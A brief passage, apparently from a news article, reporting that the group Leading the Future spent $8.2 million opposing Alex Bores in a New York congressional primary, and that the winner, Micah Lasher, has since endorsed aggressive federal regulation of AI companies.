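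It is unclear how much the money has achieved. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.
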